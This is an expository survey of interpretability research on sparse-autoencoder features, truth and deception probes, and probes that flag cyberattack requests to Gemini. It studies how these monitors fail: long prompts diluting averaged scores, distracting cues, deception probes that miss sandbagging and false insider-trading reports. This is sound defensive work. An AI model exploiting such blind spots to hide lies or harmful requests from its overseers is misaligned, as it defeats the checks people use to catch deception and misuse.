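Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about weak activations, because the strongest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and setting the weakest to zero can make a feature more specific without increasing reconstruction error much. These are good reasons if the aim is to steer the model by turning a feature up.

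This defence is weaker if the feature has to serve as an alarm. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on misspelled variable names, division by zero and other errors in code, but not on misspellings in ordinary English. The forum post considers a monitor that shuts a system down when this feature fires. A low threshold would give false alarms on code without errors, and a high one would miss some real errors. The monitor would be especially likely to miss unusual cases, since a feature may fire strongly on typical examples of a concept and only weakly on marginal ones.

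### The BERT illusion

The strongest activations can mislead researchers even about what strong activations represent, because they depend on which texts the researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied single neurons in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated a neuron most.

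For neuron 221, the top examples from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top examples began with a date and described historical events. In novels, the top examples described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and given the neuron a misleading name.

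Two people then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80% of 25 neurons, but also for 82% of 33 random directions in activation space. Both found a pattern in 14% of the random sets of sentences. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the activations. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to be similar. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the farthest sentences in one dataset differ from those in another. A convincing set of top examples therefore doesn't show that the direction represents a concept.

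The figure of 2.5 patterns is for neurons and probably doesn't apply to SAE features, since Templeton and colleagues found random SAE features much easier to interpret than random neurons. But researchers often name SAE features in the same way, from the top examples in one collection of text. If a kind of text is rare in that collection, its absence from the top examples is only weak evidence that the feature doesn't respond to it.

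### Weak activations and missed examples

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured how interpretable features are at different activation strengths. They showed a person five short texts, four of which activated the same feature with similar strength. The person had to pick the one that didn't activate it, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

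Across 56 features from a small model, people were right 65% of the time overall and 78% when the texts came from the strongest activations. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still clearly above chance, and it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable features, so weak activations are not just noise. However, the task only tests whether texts with similar activation strengths have something in common, so it doesn't show whether a name based on the strongest activations also describes the weaker ones.

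Another version of the task suggests that a feature often doesn't stand for a single concept that is either present or absent. All five texts now activated the feature, but one came from a different range of strengths. When one weak example was mixed with four of the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. If the feature stood for a single concept in this way, weak and strong examples should look alike, and the model should do no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

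A feature can also fail to fire when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new text with the same meaning as a feature's known examples, then checked whether the feature fired. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to fire on the new text, even though human judges confirmed that it resembled the examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got larger, in all seven types of SAE tested. Rare concepts need larger dictionaries to get their own features, but the larger size may also make features less reliable.

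### Whether rare features recur

If one SAE finds a feature for a rare concept, another trained from a different random start might not. Song and colleagues trained several SAEs on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, changing only the random start, and matched each feature with its closest counterpart in another run. They measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

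| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A similarity of 0.51 is low enough to matter for interpretation. A language model rated how well the written explanations of matched features agreed in meaning. Pairs with similarities between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1 out of 10, compared with 8.3 for more similar pairs.

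Frequency may matter less among more common features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single training run which features would recur in other runs. Frequency alone gave an AUROC of 0.610, while six measures together gave 0.869. The best single measure was how close a feature lies to its neighbours in the dictionary, and features in crowded regions were more likely to recur. But the study left out features that fired fewer than about 76 times per million tokens. That cutoff would exclude the two rarest groups in the table, so the weak result for frequency doesn't contradict Song and colleagues on the rarest features.

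Features that don't recur across training runs may still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 activations. Features that reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that reappeared in at least 95%. The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and removing them worsened the reconstruction only slightly.

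As a group, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided it differently each time. For such features, the region may be a better unit of explanation than any single direction in it. It is unclear whether this also holds for very rare concepts, because even 0.18% of tokens is 1,800 per million.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well on average long before its individual features stabilize, so the average loss is a poor indicator of their stability. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of text and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already nearly as good, but only 2% of the features closely matched a feature in the 500-million-token SAE. With 50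 million tokens, 29% did.

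## Truth probes trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a truth probe needs training examples that people have labeled true or false. People can reliably label answers to easy questions, but they mostly want a truth probe for questions they can't check, such as whether a large program contains a hidden flaw.

Adding hard questions to the training data doesn't help if the labels are wrong. In an experiment from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five people labelled examples of a task that pretrained models do far better than people. Their labels on the test examples were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, so checking for inconsistencies would not have revealed the errors. Researchers therefore train probes on easy questions and test them on hard ones whose answers they know. A probe that still works on the hard questions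 shows easy-to-hard generalization.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made the test more demanding by using models that can give the right answer but don't always do so. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets of two-answer questions. The resulting 96 models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it named Bob. In Bob's prompts, for example, models trained on addition accept a sum if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78, and models trained on city locations place a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it is in the Eastern Hemisphere.

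Each dataset has its own measure of difficulty. Addition problems count as harder when the smaller of the two numbers is larger, and questions about cities count as harder when the city has fewer inhabitants. Mallen and colleagues called the easiest quarter of each dataset easy and the hardest quarter hard. In the main experiment, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This tested whether the probes still worked when the questions were harder and the model was giving wrong answers.

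They reported the results as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{probe}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor comes from a probe that learned to predict Bob's mistaken answers, scored against the truth. The ceiling comes from a probe that learned from correct labels in Alice's prompts. On hard questions, the average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling was 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, which means an AUROC of

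$$0.53+0.75\times(0.87-0.53)\approx 0.79$$

This method gives the probe activations from contrast pairs, which are two copies of each question, each followed by a different possible answer. When training and testing covered questions of all difficulties, the method recovered 89% of the gap, an AUROC of about 0.85.

### Differences between datasets and methods

The table shows how much of the gap the best method recovered on individual datasets.

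| Dataset | All difficulties | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere of a city | 91% | 92% |
| Sentiment of a review | 92% | 92% |
| Multiplication | 90% | 88% |
| Implication or contradiction | 98% | 86% |
| Addition | 92% | 81% |
| Squaring | 80% | 75% |
| Modular addition | 71% | 73% |
| Subtraction | 94% | 49% |
| Science questions | 77% | 40% |

The table leaves out two datasets, on capitals and authors, because their floors and ceilings are so close that the percentages are meaningless. Mallen and colleagues excluded the twelfth dataset from this test because all its easy questions had the same answer.

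Testing on harder questions left recovery almost unchanged on several datasets but roughly halved it on subtraction and the science questions. The 49% recovery on subtraction corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.63.

Three of these percentages are hard to interpret. In modular addition, where the numbers start again from 0 after 112, the recovery of 73% is close to the overall figure. But the ceiling there was 0.60, so the probe's AUROC was about 0.57, and there was little for any probe to find. The low figure for the science questions is uncertain because the models behaved similarly for Alice and Bob on that dataset, which leaves a small gap and makes the percentage noisy. For hemispheres, where recovery was 92%, the "hard" cities may have been no harder for the models, because a city's population did not predict how well they did.

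The 75% also comes from the best of seven methods. The five methods that learned from labels recovered 60% to 75%, and the two unsupervised ones recovered 54% each. One of the unsupervised methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get confident and opposite scores. It needs labels only to decide which end of that direction means "true".

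An unsupervised probe needs no labels, so it could also train on the hard questions, which should avoid the problem of generalizing to them. Mallen and colleagues tried this with every question from both Alice and Bob, and recovery fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for the other method. One advantage of the unsupervised probes was that they rarely tracked Bob's answers instead of the truth.

### Why middle layers transferred better

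In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's own answer are nearly always the same, so the training data can't determine which one a probe will track. Only Bob's prompts can show which one it tracks. Early layers contained little information about either answer. Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer when the name changed to Bob. Probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's answer instead, presumably because the activations there are closer to the output. Such a probe can't be used to check the model, since it repeats the model's mistakes.

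Mallen and colleagues chose a layer without looking at Bob's questions. They took the earliest layer at which the probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing, measured on the kind of questions it was trained on. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.50, is 0.40, so an earlier layer qualifies at 0.88 or above.

The results also depended on how the models were fine-tuned to make mistakes. The main results come from a method that makes only a small adjustment to the weights. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% (excluding the largest model). They also point out that a real model might agree with the truth on every question people can check without ever using a mechanism that tracks the truth. Alice's questions would be a poor guide to such a model.

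### Easy training data for exam questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied models without planted mistakes. People supplied most of the difficulty measures, such as a question's school grade or the number of steps in its solution. For their linear probes, they gave Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model, each question with one possible answer at a time. The probe learned from 160 questions to score the right answer highest.

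| Questions (mixed difficulty) | Asking the model directly | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | 85.9% | 89.5% |
| High-school and college science and mathematics (MMLU) | 48.3% | 53.0% |
| Trivia that combines several facts (StrategyQA) | 62.4% | 68.8% |

Hase and colleagues then tested probes on hard questions alone and compared easy with hard training data. They assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. With the same labeling budget, probes trained on easy questions did better on the hard test more often than not than probes trained on hard questions. On college questions, easy training data also gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

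To compare easy and hard training data directly, they defined the supervision gap recovered:

$$\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. If the model gets 50% without training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, training on easy questions has recovered 80% of the gap.

The study's headline recovery figure of 70% to 100% comes from in-context learning, in which researchers put a few solved examples in the prompt instead of training a probe. Recovery was 96% to 100% on school science but lower on the two datasets that need multi-step reasoning, StrategyQA (72%) and GSM8K (79%). These estimates are very rough. The margin of error for StrategyQA is plus or minus 93 percentage points, so easy examples may have given no benefit on that dataset.

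Across training methods, results on college questions were somewhat worse when the training questions were much easier. For in-context learning, recovery was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. On the reasoning datasets, several models also did worse on hard questions as the examples got easier.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found weaker generalization when they measured difficulty for models instead of people. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of thousands of language models, divided each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, and fine-tuned models on one group at a time. The benefit of training shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test groups grew, and sometimes the fine-tuned model did worse than the original.

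Most human measures had little relation to these difficulty scores, which may explain part of the disagreement. A college question isn't necessarily much harder for a language model than a school question. Still, Hase and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy fell as questions got harder by the human measures. The results of Kordi and colleagues are only indirect evidence about probes, because fine-tuning changes the model while a probe only reads from it.

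### Counting and arithmetic

Some probes fail after a much smaller increase in difficulty. Poulis and colleagues, whose probes for simple facts worked on negated statements only in the middle and later layers, also tested statements that require counting. An easy one is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille," and the harder version lists five cities. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on two-city statements was almost perfect on two-city statements but had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city statements.

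Both versions require the same knowledge of where cities are, so obscure facts can't explain the drop. Poulis and colleagues suspect that with only two cities, the model just checks both rather than counting. When they trained and tested probes on lists of the same length, performance fell at three cities, which supports this idea. Adding a fourth and fifth city made little further difference.

Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did well on new equations of the same kind, worse with two operations and worse again with three. Even after training on two operations, its AUROC on three stayed below 0.65. For the factual statements, the difficulty boundary was the same in all four models tested, which had two to nine billion parameters. However, harder statements were also longer, so length may account for some of the effect.

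Probes seem to have less trouble with simple logical combinations. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, although they did better with "and".

### Distracting features and questions without answers

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested easy-to-hard probes on data with complications that standard benchmarks lack. They trained the probe on simple comparisons of two numbers, then used it to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. In one version, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This reduced accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most of the methods tested, which included unsupervised probes and prompting.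 Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that a feature reduces accuracy more when it is more prominent in the model's activations.

Another task was to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones. The easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B version. A CCS probe trained on a set in which half the examples were malicious reached 0.75 with the 8B model, so that model's activations contained more of the relevant information than the easy-to-hard probe captured.

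A third test mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good probe should score the solutions very high or very low and the opinions near the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variance in scores that came from the mathematics. A share of 50% means the probe is equally confident about both kinds of statement. Every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. A confident score from one of these probes is therefore poor evidence that the question has a factual answer.

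### Lies in unfamiliar situations

Deception probes have a related problem. Researchers can easily produce simple lies for training, but they want to detect lies in situations they haven't thought of. Those situations aren't always harder than the training examples.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 for most earlier probes on models playing a character who asserts falsehoods. In a stricter version, the honest reply and the lie both follow the instruction to play this character, so a probe can't identify the lie by detecting the instruction. Many probes did much worse on this version, and some fell below chance. Two earlier probes hardly changed; one went from 0.906 to 0.901. A new probe, trained to avoid such cues, scored at least 0.900 in each of three models.

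*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested truth probes on medical questions and found failures with negation and with questions from a different source, but switching between formal and informal language left the truth direction largely intact.

Results also vary widely between models. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested a probe that uses a follow-up question asking the model whether it lied. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.68 for Qwen3-4B, 0.82 for the newer Qwen3.5-4B and 0.93 for Qwen3.5-27B. Failures in small, older models may overstate the problem in current ones, although these figures don't compare easy lies with hard ones.

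### Missing information or the wrong direction

A probe trained on easy questions can fail on hard ones for two broad reasons. The activations may not contain the answer, perhaps because the model doesn't know it, or they may contain it along a direction the probe didn't learn. Researchers can distinguish these by training a second probe on hard questions and testing it on other hard questions. If the second probe works, the activations did contain the answer and the first probe had learned the wrong direction.

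Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, made this comparison for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one probe on role-play and tested it on new kinds of deception, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and false reports about insider trading. They then trained probes directly on the new kinds. The table compares their results with those of two studies described above.

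| Test | AUROC of probe from easy or familiar examples | AUROC of probe trained on the kind of prompt tested |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's hard questions (Mallen and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Counting among five cities (Poulis and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Insider-trading reports (Yoo and Skapars) | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Sandbagging (Yoo and Skapars) | 0.61 | 0.87 |

In all four cases, suitable training data restored much of the missing performance. Mallen and colleagues' second probe, trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts, did nearly as well as the corresponding probe in Alice's prompts. Even when the model answered wrongly, its activations still contained nearly all the information about the right answers.

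The probe trained on two-city statements scored about 1.0 on other two-city statements and 0.57 on five-city statements, a drop of 0.43. Training on five-city statements raises the score on them by 0.25, so the wrong direction explains more than half of the drop. The remaining 0.18 could arise because the model can't always count the cities, because it stores the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read, or because it stores the answer at a token other than the last, which was the only one probed. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could judge the statements, which would help to decide between these explanations.

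For three-operation arithmetic, it seems more likely that the model's activations lack information about whether the equation is correct. Even a probe trained on such equations had an AUROC of only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct.

You can sometimes tell from the score alone that a probe has learned the wrong direction. Garg re-examined published truth probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another. On statements that one number is smaller than another, the probe for a 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time, when it would have been right about half the time if the activations had contained nothing useful. The probe had probably learned something close to "the first number is larger", which makes a statement true in one dataset and false in the other. The probe for a 70-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time. After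 training on both kinds of comparison, the probes for both models were right 97% of the time on an unrelated task, judging translations from Spanish.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from such failures. In that paper, probes trained on different tasks pointed in dissimilar directions and relied on few of the same features, which suggests that a model has several incompatible representations of truth. But the tasks could still share a truth direction, because activations have thousands of dimensions and many different directions can separate the same training examples.

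Yoo and Skapars found evidence of such a shared direction. They broke the role-play activations down into their 100 main directions of variation and searched for a subset that would transfer. With about 15 of these directions, a probe whose weights came only from role-play had an AUROC of 0.93 on the insider-trading reports, almost as high as that of the probe trained on those reports. On sandbagging, about 14 directions gave an AUROC of 0.83. The search chose the subset using labelled examples of the new kinds of deception, so it shows that a transferable direction exists but doesn't show that researchers could find it without those labels.

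A good score from the second probe is weaker evidence than it may seem. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*) showed in a simulation that linear probes could recover the underlying variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 random features. With enough features, a probe can itself compute part of what researchers credit to the model. It can also use cues that happen to correlate with the correct label in the hard set. Testing the same probe on an untrained network, and on hard questions from another source, would help rule out both possibilities.

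The comparison also needs correct labels for hard questions, which people lack on the tasks where they most want a probe. So researchers can run it only on stand-in tasks with known answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that a probe could fail unnoticed on a real task without known answers.

Some methods can improve the direction without labels from the hard set. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the role-play examples at the two ends of each of their 100 directions and judge whether the contrast was likely to apply elsewhere. A probe that used only the 19 top-rated directions closed 78% of the gap to the best subset on insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. More training data may also help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained deception probes for three large recent models on 28 families of scenarios, and the probes' scores on separate test scenarios were still rising at about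 153,000 training examples.

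## Misuse probes on long and borderline prompts

A developer that wants to catch harmful requests needs a check that runs on every prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Researchers train these probes on inputs that are convenient to collect but need them to work on other kinds, as with the truth probes trained on easy questions.

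The developer could instead check every prompt with a second language model, but this could double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe uses activations that Gemini already computes, so it adds only a small calculation. Kramár and colleagues put its cost at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's.

### From token scores to a prompt score

Gemini computes activations for every token, so a probe can give each token a score, but the developer needs one decision per prompt. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens, two simple ways to combine the scores are

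$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j\qquad\qquad \text{maximum}=\max_j s_j$$

Suppose a probe scores harmful tokens 8 and all others −1, and raises an alarm when the average score is above 0 (invented figures). If 50 of a prompt's 100 tokens are harmful, the average is 3.5 and the alarm goes off. If the prompt has 900,000 tokens and the same 50 are harmful, the average is almost exactly −1 and the alarm doesn't go off. The average is positive only when more than one token in nine is harmful.

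Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but a single stray high score can cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by chance, a harmless prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at 1,000 tokens and a 59% chance at 900,000.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. The weights still have to add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of small weights can outweigh a few large ones. Kramár and colleagues' preferred design takes the weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens, and then the highest of these averages:

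$$\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the learned weight of token $j$. The full design uses ten sets of weights and scores. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 8 among nine scoring −1 gives −0.1, which raises no alarm. Ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring 8, give 8 regardless of the prompt's length.

### Results on long prompts

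Kramár and colleagues made long test prompts by combining short requests with the contents of code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers chose each probe's alarm threshold using separate validation prompts, none of them long, and counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
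|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, maximum used in testing | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

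The linear probe is a weak baseline because the researchers had tuned their training setup for larger probes. But the attention probe, which did well on short attacks, still missed 88% of the long ones. At one point the paper says this probe's problem on long prompts is too many false alarms, but it gave none in this test.

The ten-token windows closed most of the gap without any training on long prompts, so Gemini's activations must have contained the information needed to recognise most of the long attacks. The attention probe failed because of how it combined the token scores, not because the information was missing or the direction was wrong.

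Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the memory of Google's chips. In the automated search, a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code, and the researchers kept the versions with the best validation scores. The validation data included some long prompts, so the result is a less clean test of generalization. The probe found by the search did not perform significantly differently, in the statistical sense, from the one using ten-token windows.

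Kramár and colleagues used Gemma-2 9B to compare the designs on public datasets whose test examples resembled the training examples. The attention probe was among the best, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed its weakness.

Dilution also affects other kinds of detectors and shorter prompts. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested detectors that read text in 512-token windows, and found that the detectors flagged some passages in isolation but flagged them as rarely as 2% of the time inside a legal contract.

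### Borderline prompts and conversations

Some harmless prompts closely resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software vulnerability. These prompts are ambiguous because people may disagree about them, which is different from what "ambiguous" means on a data map. Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled both these lookalike prompts and the short attacks. The test conversations are synthetic. Some become openly malicious after several turns, while others discuss security throughout without becoming openly malicious.

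| Classifier | False alarms on lookalike prompts | False alarms on harmless security conversations | Attack conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-token windows | 6.7% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Ten-token windows, stricter threshold | 2.0% | 1.6% | 39.4% |
| Design found by automated search | 5.4% | 6.6% | 32.1% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 7.0% | 4.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 14.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |
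| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | 6.7% | 13.1% | 20.9% |

None of the designs that solved the length problem did well on attack conversations. The attention probe with a maximum missed only 2.7% of them, but it flagged 70.5% of the harmless conversations. Part of the reason may be that the training set contained only 41 attack conversations, compared with 1,928 short attacks. But the two Gemini models, which had no such training, also missed many attack conversations, so more data might not be enough.

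These percentages are imprecise. They are consistent with about 149 lookalike prompts and 61 harmless conversations. The windowed probe would then have raised ten false alarms on the lookalike prompts (6.7%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 12%) and seven on the harmless conversations (11.5%, with an interval of about 6% to 22%).

Disputed labels add to the uncertainty. If another expert decided that five of those ten lookalike prompts were attacks, the false-alarm rate would fall to 3.5%. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of the poor results in their tests, although they believe that every classifier still has much room to improve. They don't report how often experts agreed, so we can't tell how much of the 6.7% comes from the probe's errors, or what score a second expert would get.

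One way to handle unclear prompts is to set two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe alone classifies prompts that score very low or very high, and a language model classifies those in between. Combining a probe with Flash gave a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Flash alone had a lower overall error than any of the probes (2.0%, compared with 2.5% for the best probe trained only on short prompts), although the paper states that this probe outperformed all the language models. The windowed probe did score better than Flash and Pro under an alternative scoring that gave missed attacks less weight.

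### Statements that are neither true nor false

The two-threshold method assumes that unclear inputs get middling scores, but research on truth probes suggests that they often don't. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned anything about Staakess, so it has no basis for treating the statement as true or false.

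An ordinary truth probe compares a single score with a threshold, so it labels every statement either true or false. Converting the score into a probability still makes less support for "true" count as more support for "false". A probability of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe works badly.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave two-way probes a way to abstain. They used separate true and false statements to work out which scores are typical of each label, and counted a statement as "neither" unless its score was typical of exactly one of them. This helped little with the invented cities:

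| Model | Labelled true | Labelled false | Labelled neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemma-7B | 4% | 79% | 16% |

Most of the invented statements got scores typical of real truths in some models and of real falsehoods in others. The confident scores that Canavan and colleagues found for political opinions are a similar problem.

The three-way method trains three probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from all others, then converts their scores into three probabilities. It also uses every token of the statement, whereas the two-way probes use only the last. On the city statements in Llama-3-8B, the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 is perfect and 0 is guessing) rose from 0.66 to 0.99.

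The comparison favours the three-way probe because its training data included invented statements and the two-way probe's did not. The three-way probe might also have learned to recognise made-up words instead of a lack of knowledge. A Llama-3-8B probe trained on invented medicines and diseases still scored 0.77 on the city statements, so it hadn't just learned what made-up city names look like, but it could have learned a more general cue for unfamiliar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge the need to check whether invented names are a good stand-in for unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. Real but obscure cities would be a better test.

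In a follow-up, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) separated wholly invented statements from familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." They retrained probes with one group or the other labelled as true, then counted how many facts the probes no longer classified as true. They also tested the model without probes by placing 100 of the statements in the prompt before asking about a fact.

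Invented statements generally disrupted the judgments more than familiar fiction did, especially in the version with prompts, where models often stopped accepting more than half of the truths they had previously accepted. In an exploratory analysis, the affected truths often involved ambiguity, technical terms or obscure concepts. How researchers label unclear training examples can therefore change how a probe classifies clear ones. The same could happen to a misuse probe if experts drew the line between harmless and harmful security questions differently, but neither study tested this.

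### Rare attacks among a million prompts

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a million prompts include 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless security questions (invented numbers). The table applies the windowed probe's measured rates for short prompts to this example. These include false-alarm rates on ordinary prompts of 0.7% at the usual threshold and 0.21% at the stricter one.

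| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Alarms, usual threshold | Alarms, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 91 | 83 |
| Harmless security question | 10,000 | 671 | 201 |
| Other harmless prompt | 989,900 | 6,929 | 2,079 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 7,691 | 2,363 |

About 1 alarm in 85 is a real attack at the usual threshold, and about 1 in 28 at the stricter one. The probe is almost ten times as likely to raise a false alarm on a security question as on an ordinary prompt, but most false alarms still come from ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a lot of weight when they chose the threshold.

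If $\pi$ is the proportion of prompts that are attacks, $h$ the proportion of attacks caught and $f$ the false-alarm rate over all harmless prompts, the proportion of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}$$

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, $f$ would have to be about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless prompts. A rate that low is hard to measure, because the roughly 33,000 ordinary short prompts in Kramár and colleagues' test set would produce only three false alarms. If those prompts came from unscreened traffic with the same proportion of attacks, they would also contain about three real attacks that would be counted as false alarms.

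A second check helps much more than a stricter threshold. If Flash reviewed every alarm raised at the usual threshold and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 84 real attacks and 116 false alarms would remain, so 42% of the remaining alarms would be real. Harmless security questions would account for 95 of the false alarms, so borderline prompts would now be the main source of error. In practice, a prompt that misleads the probe is probably more likely than most to mislead Flash too, so more false alarms would get through.

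## How to report interpretability results by difficulty

Kramár and colleagues found that their attention probe failed on long prompts because they scored those prompts separately. Researchers can report results for circuits, features and other probes in the same way, in six steps:

1. Choose a measure of difficulty, ambiguity or rarity that doesn't depend on the explanation under test.
2. Define the strata, the groups of inputs that will get separate scores, before seeing how well the explanation does on them.
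3. Have people check the labels of the hardest inputs.
4. Collect enough inputs in every stratum.
5. Score each stratum, separating inputs that the model gets right from inputs that it gets wrong.
6. State which inputs the claim covers.

### Choosing the strata and checking the labels

The first step rules out measures of difficulty that depend on the explanation being tested. If researchers sort prompts by the KL divergence between a circuit and the model, the "hard" group will by construction consist of the circuit's failures. If they call a statement hard when a truth probe scores it close to the threshold, the probe's confident mistakes will count as easy. Human error rates, sampled answers and training-data counts avoid this problem.

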